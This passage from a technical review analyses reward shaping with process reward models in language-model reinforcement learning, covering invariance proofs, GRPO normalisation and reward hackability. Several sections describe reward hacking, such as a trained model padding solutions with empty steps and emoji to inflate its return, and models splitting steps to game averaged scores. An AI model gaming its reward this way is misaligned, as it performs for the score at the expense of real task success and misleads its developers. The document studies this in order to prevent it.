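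Any set of token rewards passes that test, including the step scores of response B. The proof includes no check of the final potential, which is r and so differs between responses. The conclusion still holds without a KL penalty. The weights add up to 1, so the total reward is 2r, and doubling every score does not change which response is best. With a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. For two responses with scores of 2 and 1 and β = 1, this raises the factor in favour of the better one from 2.7 to 7.4.

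Chan and colleagues also describe a version that spreads only part of the score and leaves the rest at the end. The total reward is then r, so the added reward sums to zero and the optimum is unchanged with or without a KL penalty. The same holds when they spread the whole score, a case they exclude from their argument for invariance.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distributes the score differently. It runs the reward model on each prefix and gives each token the change in score that it causes. In a correct answer to whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, the word "Yes" receives most of the score, whereas ordinary training would give the entire score at the end. The token rewards replace the final score and add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change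 the optimal policy. Replacing the final score is equivalent to adding the token rewards and subtracting the final score at the last token. The result requires γ = 1 because *RED* uses undiscounted differences.

They report better question-answering scores than ordinary PPO with three base models. Since the two rewards have the same optimal policy, the gain must come from how training approaches that policy. In the same experiments, the attention-based method did worse than ordinary PPO, even though it also preserves the ranking of responses.

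*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, prompts the model for a provisional answer before and after a tool call and rewards the change in correctness. The paper proves invariance for potentials that are zero at the end, but it describes its own use of the result as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". One reason it gives is that the provisional answer only approximates the value of the state. That would be harmless, because the theorem holds for any potential. The other, more serious reason is that the method applies the signal to whole responses instead of adding a difference at every step. A single difference across the call leaves a total that depends on what the model wrote. Full cancellation would also need a reward for the text before the call and a deduction at the end.

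#### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, want to reward clear and efficient reasoning as well as correct answers. They trained a "thinking reward model" on 103,000 pairs of solutions. All of these solutions had correct answers, and another language model had judged which of each pair was better reasoned. In reinforcement learning, a response then earns

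r = v(1 − α + ασ),

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is the thinking score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A correct response earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its reasoning, and a wrong one earns nothing.

Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as v alone. The proof defines the potential of a text as its thinking score if the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The differences add up to the score of the finished response minus the score of the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the prompt's score to zero, so the summed bonus is the score of the finished response.

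That sum is the terminal potential, and it varies among correct responses, so the terminal condition fails. The proof sets the potential to zero only at the prompt, where any value would have been harmless. If the potential were also zero at the end, the bonus would sum to zero for every response. The potential also depends on whether the eventual answer is correct, which an unfinished text does not determine.

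The proof then repeats the Bellman argument for the 1999 theorem, but that argument fails at the last token. It holds only if the future value there, in the shaped problem, is −α times the final score. No action follows the end of a response, so the future value is zero with or without the bonus.

Two correct responses with thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.3 provide a counterexample. Under v alone, both receive a reward of 1, so a policy that writes each half the time is optimal. With the bonus, they get 0.98 and 0.86, so that policy averages 0.92, less than the 0.98 from always writing the first response. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by 3.3.

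Gating the reward on correctness with the factor v preserves part of the theorem's conclusion. The lowest reward for a correct response is 0.8, so a wrong response can never earn more than a correct one. If some policy always answers correctly, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal under v alone. The bonus only makes some of the original optimal policies suboptimal.

Because a real model can't always answer correctly, the bonus can reduce accuracy. Suppose one version of the model is right 90 per cent of the time, with an average thinking score of 0.1 on its correct responses, and another is right 80 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.9. The less accurate version has the higher expected reward, 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 compared with 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738. The gate limits this loss of accuracy. Since correct responses always earn between 0.8 and 1, the model with the highest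 expected reward must have at least 80 per cent of the accuracy of the most accurate model available.

Zhang, Li and colleagues did not observe such a loss. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Adding the bonus to the outcome reward raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, and by 2.0 to 3.8 points on five mathematics benchmarks. In the runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, the thinking score kept rising with the bonus but soon levelled off without it. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to the bonus distinguishing between correct solutions, which the outcome reward treats alike. That explanation is plausible, but it requires the bonus to have different totals for different correct responses, which invariance under a KL penalty would forbid.

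#### A learned shaping function

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar claim for a method without a gate. The original reward is the score of a model trained on human preferences. Chu adds α = 0.3 times the output of a small network that reads the prompt and the whole response. The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks before reinforcement learning starts, and its parameters then stay fixed.

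The theorem assumes that the network's output F(y) is a sum of token-level differences, γφ(text up to and including the token) − φ(text before it). With γ = 1, the sum is φ(y) − φ(prompt), which depends on the policy because the terminal state in text generation is the entire response y, and the policy chooses y. Chu's proof sketch correctly notes that the sum depends only on the initial and terminal states, but wrongly concludes that it does not depend on the policy.

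Chu keeps the network close to the required form by adding a "conservation loss" that penalises the network's distance from the nearest sum of potential differences. That distance can always be zero, by the argument from prefixes. For any response score, let φ be zero on every unfinished text and equal to the score divided by γ on the finished one. The token-level differences then add up to that score. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034 as evidence that the optimum barely moves, and concedes that the guarantee is exact only when the loss is zero. But even a loss of zero would not show that the optimum is unchanged, because any score can be written as such a sum. The loss may still be useful, since removing it lowered performance by about 3.2 per cent.

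Another part of the training pushes the network away from invariance. Chu trains it so that the combined reward is higher for a preferred response than for a rejected response to the same prompt. A shaping reward that depended only on the prompt would cancel in this comparison, so the network can reduce this part of its loss only by rewarding responses to the same prompt differently.

The KL penalty in these runs is weak (β = 0.004), so small differences in the shaping reward have large effects on the optimum. If the network scores one response 0.1 higher than another, the shaping factor between them is exp(0.3 × 0.1 / 0.004) = e^7.5, or about 1,800. The other response would need a base reward 0.03 higher to offset this. Nothing in the method prevents a response with a lower base reward from becoming more probable than one with a higher base reward.

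Chu also argues that the shaping can't reduce performance in expectation because it preserves the optimal policy. Even a truly invariant reward would not guarantee that, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's stuck agents show. Still, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, adding the shaping reward raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent, and accuracy on MATH from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent. An invariant version could not have produced these gains in the same way, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and a shaping total that was equal for all responses to a prompt would have dropped out of the update. If the shaping caused the improvement, it did so by changing which responses the model should prefer.

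## How a step score enters the policy update

The sum of the shaping rewards over a response determines the optimal policy, but the optimiser uses a separate number, Ψₜ, for each token. The same step scores can produce very different values of Ψₜ depending on how they enter the update, so a PRM that misleads training with one method may have no effect with another.

### Three routes to the gradient

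Take a response with K steps, where rₖ is the score of step k, R is the outcome reward and α is the weight of the step scores. Under cumulative credit, every token in step k receives

Ψ = R + α Σ_{j≥k} rⱼ.

This is the reward-to-go of the additive objective, so a step gets credit for its own score and for all the scores it leads to. Under immediate credit, the later scores drop out:

Ψ = R + α rₖ.

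In invariant shaping, the score enters as a difference of potentials. Write sₖ for the text before step k, set γ to 1, and let the potential of the finished response be zero. The differences from step k onwards then cancel, except for the first potential:

Ψ = R + Σ_{j≥k} [Φ(sⱼ₊₁) − Φ(sⱼ)] = R − Φ(sₖ).

The table applies the three formulas to responses A and B, with α = 1. For invariant shaping, the potential is the PRM's latest score, except at the prompt and at the end, where it is zero.

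| Route | A, first step | A, last step | B, first step | B, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative credit | 8.6 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| Immediate credit | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Invariant shaping | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

Cumulative credit gives the opening of the wrong response a higher value than the opening of the correct one, because thirteen scores follow it. Immediate credit removes that advantage, since extra steps add nothing to the credit of earlier ones, but it also ignores a step's effect on later scores. If a restatement of the problem scores 0.95 and a useful substitution scores 0.6, immediate credit favours the restatement by 0.35α, even if the substitution would have raised every later score. Immediate credit therefore does not give the gradient of the additive objective, because it effectively sets the discount factor for step scores to zero.

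Both additive routes are in use. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds a process signal that it carries from later steps to earlier ones. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) gives each action by an agent operating a graphical interface its own process score. That score is the product of two judgements, whether the agent executed the action correctly and whether the surrounding group of actions contributed to the task.

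### Invariant shaping is a baseline

The potential Φ(sₖ) depends only on text the model wrote before step k, so it is a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that any function of the earlier states and actions can serve as one. Exact invariant shaping therefore preserves the optimum and, at every point in training, gives the same average update as the outcome reward alone.

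The potential can still change the variance of the updates. Suppose the model solves a problem 70 per cent of the time from some prefix, with an outcome reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean square of R − Φ is 0.21 + (0.7 − Φ)², which is 0.7 with no potential and 0.21 with a potential of 0.7. A poor potential makes the updates noisier. If Φ is the accumulated score, as in the deduction at the last token, the tokens in response B's last step receive −8.4. Averaged over all the continuations the model might have written, the effects of this term on the update cancel, but a batch usually contains only one continuation of that prefix, and the update makes it less probable whatever its quality.

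Standard GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response, so even this effect disappears. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient by assuming that all reward comes at the end and using the group's mean reward to estimate the prompt's value. With invariant shaping, each response's return is R − Φ(prompt). Φ(prompt) is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it, and it doesn't affect the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same as in outcome-only training, and running the PRM adds computation without changing the update.

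Many training pipelines are of this type. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods without a critic dominate and that nearly all methods assign credit from complete returns. A developer who wants a potential to affect the policy update must change either the estimator or the potential's form. *SHAPE* (2026), for example, builds its advantages from a potential but uses a discount that depends on length. If the return does not use the same discount, the potentials no longer cancel. The paper reports better accuracy with far fewer tokens, and exact shaping could not have created a preference for short solutions.

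### When earlier rewards can be left out

All three formulas leave out the scores of steps before k. This is valid only if those scores do not depend on what the model writes from step k onwards. An earlier score is then a constant with respect to the current token, so its average contribution to the gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline's is.

A PRM that reads only the prefix satisfies this condition, but a judge that scores every step after reading the finished response may not. Suppose such a judge raises the score of step 1 by 1 if step 2 checks step 1, and gives step 2 a score of 0.5 if it moves on without checking. Checking has the higher total, 1 against 0.5. But the reward-to-go at step 2 is 0 for checking and 0.5 for moving on, so training with reward-to-go teaches the model to stop checking. To fix this, training can give every token the full return, or at least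 include each score in the credit of all the tokens that can affect it.

The same condition applies to potentials. In the proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the potential of an unfinished text depends on whether its eventual answer is correct, so subtracting it is not subtracting a baseline. If Φ(sₖ) were 0.8 for responses that turn out correct and 0 for the others, correct responses would receive 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of the outcome reward of 1, and the expected gradient at that step would shrink to a fifth.

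Some common adjustments break the condition less visibly. Subtracting a response's average step score from each step's score makes the credit for earlier steps depend on later scores, and dividing by the number of steps makes it depend on the response's final length.

### Critics and steeper discounts

PPO usually estimates advantages by generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. With a critic V, define the one-step error

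δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The estimated advantage is then

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that δₜ is the original reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is V. Generalised advantage estimation is thus potential-based shaping followed by a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. When λ is 1, the potentials cancel and leave the return minus V(sₜ), which is unbiased however bad the critic is. When λ is below 1, they cancel only partly.

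Suppose a three-step response ends in a wrong answer. The chance of success is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first step and 0.1 after the second, and the critic estimates these values exactly. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the three steps receive advantages of −0.4, −0.7 and −0.1. With λ = 0, they receive +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1, which shows from a single response that the first step helped and the second did damage. Reaching the same conclusion with λ = 1 requires averaging over many responses.

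Adding a separate potential Φ to the rewards has the same effect on δₜ as replacing V with V + Φ. If the critic has fully adapted to the shaped rewards, it has learned the original value minus Φ, so V + Φ equals the original value. Until then, Φ acts as part of the critic, much as it acts as an initial guess in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning. During this period, a PRM used as the potential can speed up training without changing the optimum of the objective.

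When λ is below 1, an error in V + Φ can also push the updates in the wrong direction. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, but V + Φ is 0.3 at the new prefix and correct everywhere else. With λ = 0, the step's advantage estimate averages −0.1, although its true advantage is 0.3. With λ = 0.9 per step, the estimate includes only a tenth of the −0.4 error and averages 0.26. With λ = 1, it averages 0.3. More samples do not remove this bias, because the same error affects every response that passes through that prefix. The invariance theorem does not rule out the bias, because it applies to full returns, which the estimate does not use when λ is below 1.

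Language-model training often applies λ per token, which makes the discount compound quickly. At λ = 0.95, an error 50 tokens later gets only 8 per cent of its full weight, so a score at the end of a long step has little effect on the update for the step's first tokens.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both ends of the λ range. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on problems from MATH, using a linear critic that predicted success at each prefix from the policy's internal activations. One version credited each segment of a solution with the change in predicted success (λ = 0), and the other subtracted the prediction from the final reward (λ = 1). Over 24 random seeds and with equal numbers of generated tokens, the first version ended 0.4 percentage points below outcome-only GRPO, a difference compatible with zero,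 and the second ended 0.7 points above it. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal training time the two versions ended 1.2 and 0.7 points below outcome-only GRPO, respectively. A good baseline helped very little here, but the solutions were at most 380 tokens long, and credit assignment is harder in longer ones.

### What group normalisation does to a mixed reward

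GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a further difference between additive and invariant scores. Suppose each response receives R + αs, where s is its summed step score. If every answer in the group is right, or every answer is wrong, the outcome reward drops out. The advantage becomes

Âᵢ = α(sᵢ − s̄) / (α σₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the step totals. The weight α has cancelled. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the scores hardly vary.)

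For instance, four wrong responses with step totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 receive advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether α is 10 or 0.01. In a group of four with one correct answer, the outcome reward alone gives 1.73 to the correct response and −0.58 to the others. A developer who sets α to 0.01 to be safe therefore still gets a step signal of nearly full strength on the prompts where no correct answer counteracts it. If the response with a total of 8 is just the longest one, the update trains the model to write longer wrong answers.

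*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) finds the first wrong step in a solution and rewards the last token before it, so that the model can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. In groups where every answer is right, the same calculation can penalise correct answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves that when the rewards in such a group differ only by a length penalty, every response longer than the group's average gets a negative advantage, however small the penalty's weight.

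Filtering is a partial defence. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same result and samples replacements. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) points out that the filter can fail if a developer configures it to compare combined scores. Four wrong answers with different step scores then look like a varied group, so the filter keeps them.

Invariant shaping adds the same total to every response, so uniform groups still produce no update under standard GRPO. That avoids the amplification, but the model learns nothing from prompts it always fails.

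#### A bounded reward that took over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how large the amplification can be. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The step reward was 0.1 times the change in this score. Over an episode, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the step rewards can shift the return by at most 0.1.

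All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation, without filtering, collapsed or stalled. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Final success rates were 1, 0 and 1 per cent with α set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, as its cancellation would suggest. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level reached without the prediction reward.

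The bound on the return did not help because the software never normalised returns. It compared each step's reward with those of all the other steps in the group, up to 200 of them, and applied the result to that step's tokens alone. With such immediate credit, potential differences do not cancel, because cancellation requires each step's credit to include the differences from later steps. In generalised advantage estimation, this is close to setting λ to 0 with a potential that measures something other than the chance of success. The non-zero final potential and the step-by-step normalisation violate the invariance theorem's conditions more directly than the potential's dependence on the agent's own predictions, which is Wang's explanation for the theorem's failure. Those predictions are part of the transcript and the program scores them by a fixed rule, so the theorem could cover them.

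#### Normalising the terms separately

A developer can standardise the outcome and the step scores separately before adding them, as *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* does. At the level of whole responses, the advantage is

Â = (R − R̄)/σ_R + α(s − s̄)/σₛ.

In a uniform group the first term is zero and the second keeps its weight α, so a small weight now has a small effect. But α applies to the normalized scores. Multiplying through by σ_R shows that one point of the original step score counts for ασ_R/σₛ points of outcome reward. In a group of four with one correct answer, σ_R is 0.433. With α = 0.2, the effective weight is 0.17 when the step totals have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1.73 when it is 0.05. Dividing by σₛ therefore amplifies step scores most when they barely differ between responses, and those differences may be mostly noise.

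*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) keeps the weight fixed by standardising only the outcome reward. It trains vision-language models to avoid unnecessary calls to an image tool by applying a penalty ρ to each one. If the outcome and penalty were combined before standardising, penalties of 0.05 and 0.5 would give the same update in a group where all answers are correct. The paper's method instead subtracts the group mean from the penalty term without dividing by the standard deviation, so each additional unnecessary call lowers the advantage by exactly ρ. In groups of eight with both correct and wrong answers, a correct response always ranks above a wrong one if the total penalty stays below about 1.87. The same method would work for step scores, with this limit applied to the maximum difference between two responses' weighted totals.

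### Process-supervised GRPO and its successors

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also included a version with step scores. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group. The algorithm normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all these scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response, with no separate outcome term. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, the paper reports that this version outperformed GRPO with one score per response.

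If the group consists of responses A and B, the mean step score is 0.747 and the standard deviation is 0.085. After normalization, each step of A scores 1.80 and each step of B scores −0.55, so the first step of A receives 7.2 and the first step of B receives −7.2. The correct response now receives the higher value, but length still matters. With the mean and standard deviation held fixed, a response with steps like B's would receive only −1.7 if it stopped after three steps, and one with steps like A's would receive 14.4 if it continued to eight. Subtracting the mean from each step lowers the total by a fixed amount per step, and the model can avoid further deductions by stopping early. The subtraction is therefore not a baseline, because the number of remaining steps depends on what the model writes.

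Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call this the "cumulative trap" and identify two further problems. Normalising process, outcome and format scores together lets each distort the others, and the steps that the PRM scores may not match the logical decisions in the solution. Their method, PASS, adjusts the scores before GRPO's update. It standardises the three kinds of score separately, merges neighbouring text with similar scores into chunks that share credit, and replaces the cumulative sum with an average. They report higher accuracy than the corresponding GRPO baseline on mathematics, using a PRM, and on multi-step question answering, using a signal from a teacher model. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but the averaged score is still an additive signal that can change the optimal policy. It favours a response with a few excellent steps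 over one that needs several ordinary steps to reach the answer.

*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) also reports higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone, at 74.9 against 69.7 per cent on MATH-500 and 59.0 against 52.0 per cent on the AMC 2023 competition problems. Its method keeps the PRM frozen and centres the process bonus according to the outcome. This centring is a form of mean subtraction, which is discussed later.

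Singh and colleagues also tested a step signal that takes far more compute than their linear critic. They cut each solution into six segments, sampled four continuations at each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the fraction that succeeded. If these fractions are accurate, the credit estimates the true advantage, so even when used as immediate credit, it should on average move the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward. Measurements at the start of training supported this, and after the same number of updates, the method scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO.

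However, the continuations used 91 per cent of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the method made 50 updates to outcome-only GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. Comparing by tokens overstates the extra computation, since generating text takes less computation than training on it, but the method was still 7.8 points behind at equal training time. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 2.2 points, measured at the training time of the one-continuation version.

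A large weight on the step credits lowered accuracy even when the step signal pointed in the right direction. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, Singh and colleagues centred and normalised the step credits within each response before adding them. With weights of up to 1, accuracy stayed within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower, although the step signal agreed closely with an independent estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy throughout the run. The policy also moved about 30 times as far from the initial model, measured by KL divergence, as it did with the low weights.

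## Adding step scores to the return

Under the additive objective, a response y earns R(y) + αS(y), where R is the outcome reward, S is the sum of the step scores and α is their weight. Take a correct response c and a wrong response w to the same prompt. The wrong one earns more exactly when

α[S(w) − S(c)] > R(c) − R(w),

that is, when the weighted gap in summed step scores exceeds the gap in outcome reward. Response B beats response A by 9.1 to 8.6 at α = 1 because its step total is 5.5 higher, while its outcome reward is only 5 lower. The order changes at α = 5/5.5, or about 0.91. At α = 0.9, response A is ahead by 8.24 to 8.19.

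A model that can write thirteen steps in a wrong solution may also be able to write thirteen in a correct one, which would earn 16.7 if each step scored 0.9. A model that could write anything would therefore produce padded correct answers. A real model often can't find the correct answer, and the same condition then applies to averages. A change in the policy raises the expected return if α times the gain in the average step total exceeds 5 times the loss in accuracy. With α = 1, adding one step scored 0.7 to every response makes up for a loss of just under 14 percentage points of accuracy. Writing one more step is also much easier to learn than solving another 14 per cent of the problems.

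### Why the number of steps matters

If every step scores about c, the sum over K steps is about cK, so each additional step raises the return if c is positive and lowers it if c is negative. The sign of c is mostly a matter of convention. A PRM that outputs probabilities gives every step a positive score. Subtracting 1 from each score leaves the PRM's ranking of individual steps unchanged, but the step totals become −0.4 for response A and −3.9 for response B, so the shorter response now has the higher total. As with the mean subtraction in *DeepSeekMath*, the order can change because the model determines how many steps a response has.

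The KL penalty acts as a negative score of this kind. The expected penalty at each token is never negative, so the total tends to grow with response length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this can discourage a model from learning to reason at length, and adds a reward for longer responses to offset the effect. In its PPO experiments, the length reward consistently produced longer and more detailed reasoning. Without it, training worked in some settings and failed in others.

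A small weight doesn't solve the problem if the number of steps has no limit. With α = 0.01 and steps scored 0.7, each step adds only 0.007, but 715 steps add more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer. For any positive weight α and step score c, a wrong response with more than 5/(αc) steps earns more than a correct answer does by itself.

Limiting the number of steps makes it possible to choose a safe weight α. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and no response has more than K_max steps, any α below 5/K_max gives every correct response a higher return than every wrong one. The limit has to apply to steps because a limit of 4,000 tokens would still allow 1,000 steps of four tokens each, which would require an α below 0.005.

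*Cliff* (2026) derives a similar bound for a method that rewards the text before a wrong solution's first mistake. Each token in that text receives λ times the credit of a token in a correct solution, before the method subtracts a baseline from both. A correct solution then outranks every wrong one if λ is below the correct solution's length divided by the maximum length. Correct solutions were typically about 0.3 times the maximum length, so the paper gives 0.3 as a safe limit for λ, but a correct solution a tenth of the maximum length would need λ below 0.1. λ must be much smaller to ensure that a wrong solution can never gain by getting longer, and the main experiments set it to 0. The paper also notes that lengthening the text before the first mistake isn't always a hack, because the added text may be sound reasoning.

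Dividing by the number of steps removes the direct reward for length, but the model still controls where steps begin and end. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many small steps when the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward. A solution with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75, and adding sixteen trivial correct steps raises that to 0.95. Models did the opposite when another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so that each correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1. They put the whole solution into a single step, which earned 1. *Save the Good Prefix* acknowledges a related weakness. Its method finds steps by the markers "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, so a model can write more markers to increase the amount of text that earns a reward.

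A capped bonus is less open to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the lines contained. Further lines earned nothing, so the model had no reason to pad beyond the third. An audit of its answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems found an average of 6.1 lines. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63 against 51 per cent). Simple padding would not produce this pattern, but the paper notes that the audit can't rule out subtler forms of hacking.

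### Rewards that never conflict

A bound on α keeps correct responses above wrong ones, but training compares policies, which spread their probability over many responses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when one reward can safely stand in for another. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

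J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Two rewards are unhackable if no such conflict exists. A reward is trivial on the set if every policy in it has the same expected return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically.

Their main theorem is that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent. It applies to decision problems with finitely many states and actions, which include text generation with a length limit.

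The proof is short when policies can be blended freely. If two non-trivial rewards never conflict, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A blend follows the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as the blend with some probability p₁ under the first reward, and the blend with some probability p₂ under the second. If p₁ and p₂ differ, the blend halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which is a conflict. So p₁ equals p₂ for every π, and both rewards rank all policies identically.

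Skalse and colleagues give this argument for policies that may depend on the agent's history, and they need a longer proof for policies that depend only on the current state. The short argument is enough for text generation because the current state contains the whole history.

The theorem puts a strict limit on additive step scores. Expected returns are averages over responses, so R + αS can rank policies exactly as R does only if

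R(y) + αS(y) = aR(y) + b

for every response y, where a is a positive constant and b depends only on the prompt. The step total may therefore depend on the response only through the outcome reward. If that reward is 5 or 0, all correct responses to a prompt must have the same step total, and so must all wrong ones. Chan and colleagues' attention weights satisfy this condition, since they double every score. A PRM that gives different totals to two wrong responses violates it, but developers use PRMs precisely to distinguish between such responses.

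Conflicts occur even when α is tiny. Suppose α = 0.01 and two wrong responses to a prompt have step totals of 8 and 2. A policy that always writes the first gets a combined reward of 0.08. A policy that writes the second 99 per cent of the time and response A the rest of the time gets less, even though it is sometimes right and the first policy never is. The optimal policy still writes a correct response, because 0.01 is well below the limit under which correct responses score highest. The theorem therefore applies to training before the optimum as well as to the optimum itself. A training step can raise the combined reward and lower accuracy even when the best policies under the two rewards agree.

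Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts any conflict between two policies, even if the difference is tiny and training is unlikely to reach those policies. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice.

The theorem still holds if we keep only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. A KL limit around a reference model leaves such a set, so it can reduce the damage from a conflict but can't rule conflicts out.

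For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms and either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward for cleaning only the first two rooms never conflicts with the true reward, but a reward for cleaning only the first does, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two.

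For a single prompt and a deterministic model, the definition reduces to the gap condition at the start of this section: R and R + αS conflict only if some wrong response has a higher R + αS than some correct one. With many prompts, they can conflict even when every correct response has a higher R + αS than every wrong one. Suppose one deterministic model answers 1 prompt in 100 correctly and gives wrong responses with step totals of 2 on the rest, while another is always wrong with step totals of 8. With α = 0.01, the second model gains 0.06 on each of 99 prompts, for a total of 5.94, which is more than it loses on the remaining prompt.

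*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for a set of only two policies, the optimal policy for a learned reward and a reference policy. The guarantee covers the start and end of training, but not the policies in between. For larger sets, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a trained policy before deploying it.

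### An early demonstration

Gao and colleagues showed what can happen when nothing effectively limits the number of steps or the sum of their scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, the step scores had weight 1, and the KL penalty had weight 0.1. They trained the PRM on hard labels, each based on eight continuations by the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

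The table gives accuracy in per cent on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Training lasted five epochs, but Gao and colleagues report results from earlier in training for the two rewards that caused a collapse.

| Reward | Epoch | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | – | 24.90 | 16.79 |
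| Outcome reward | 5 | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| + learned score of the whole solution | 5 | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| + step scores | 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| + normalised step scores | 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| + normalised step scores | 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| + Clip | 5 | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| + Delta | 5 | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| + Clip, then Delta | 5 | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding the step scores cut greedy accuracy to 11.16 per cent after one epoch, less than half the untrained model's accuracy. The number of steps and the length of responses rose sharply. Adding a learned score for the whole solution had almost no effect, probably because the answer check already provides the same information more accurately.

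One response shows that the model trained with step scores had learned to raise its return by adding empty steps. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response begins with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which contain no mathematics but score 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps consist of a single emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The return for the whole response was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

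The opening steps score highly partly because of the labels. An empty phrase such as "Understand pattern" counts as correct because a strong model can still solve the problem after it. Among the later steps, the PRM rated the emoji (0.20) and the word "ready" (0.12) as probably bad. But because scores run from 0 to 1, even a bad step adds to the sum, and 42 steps at 0.12 add more than a correct answer does. If Gao and colleagues had subtracted 0.5 from every score, the emoji would have lowered the return by 0.30, but "Understand pattern" would still have raised it by 0.48.

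They confirmed the problem by editing a finished solution and comparing its return before and after. They added meaningless steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the final sentence. Under the plain step scores, the first two edits raised the return far above the original's.

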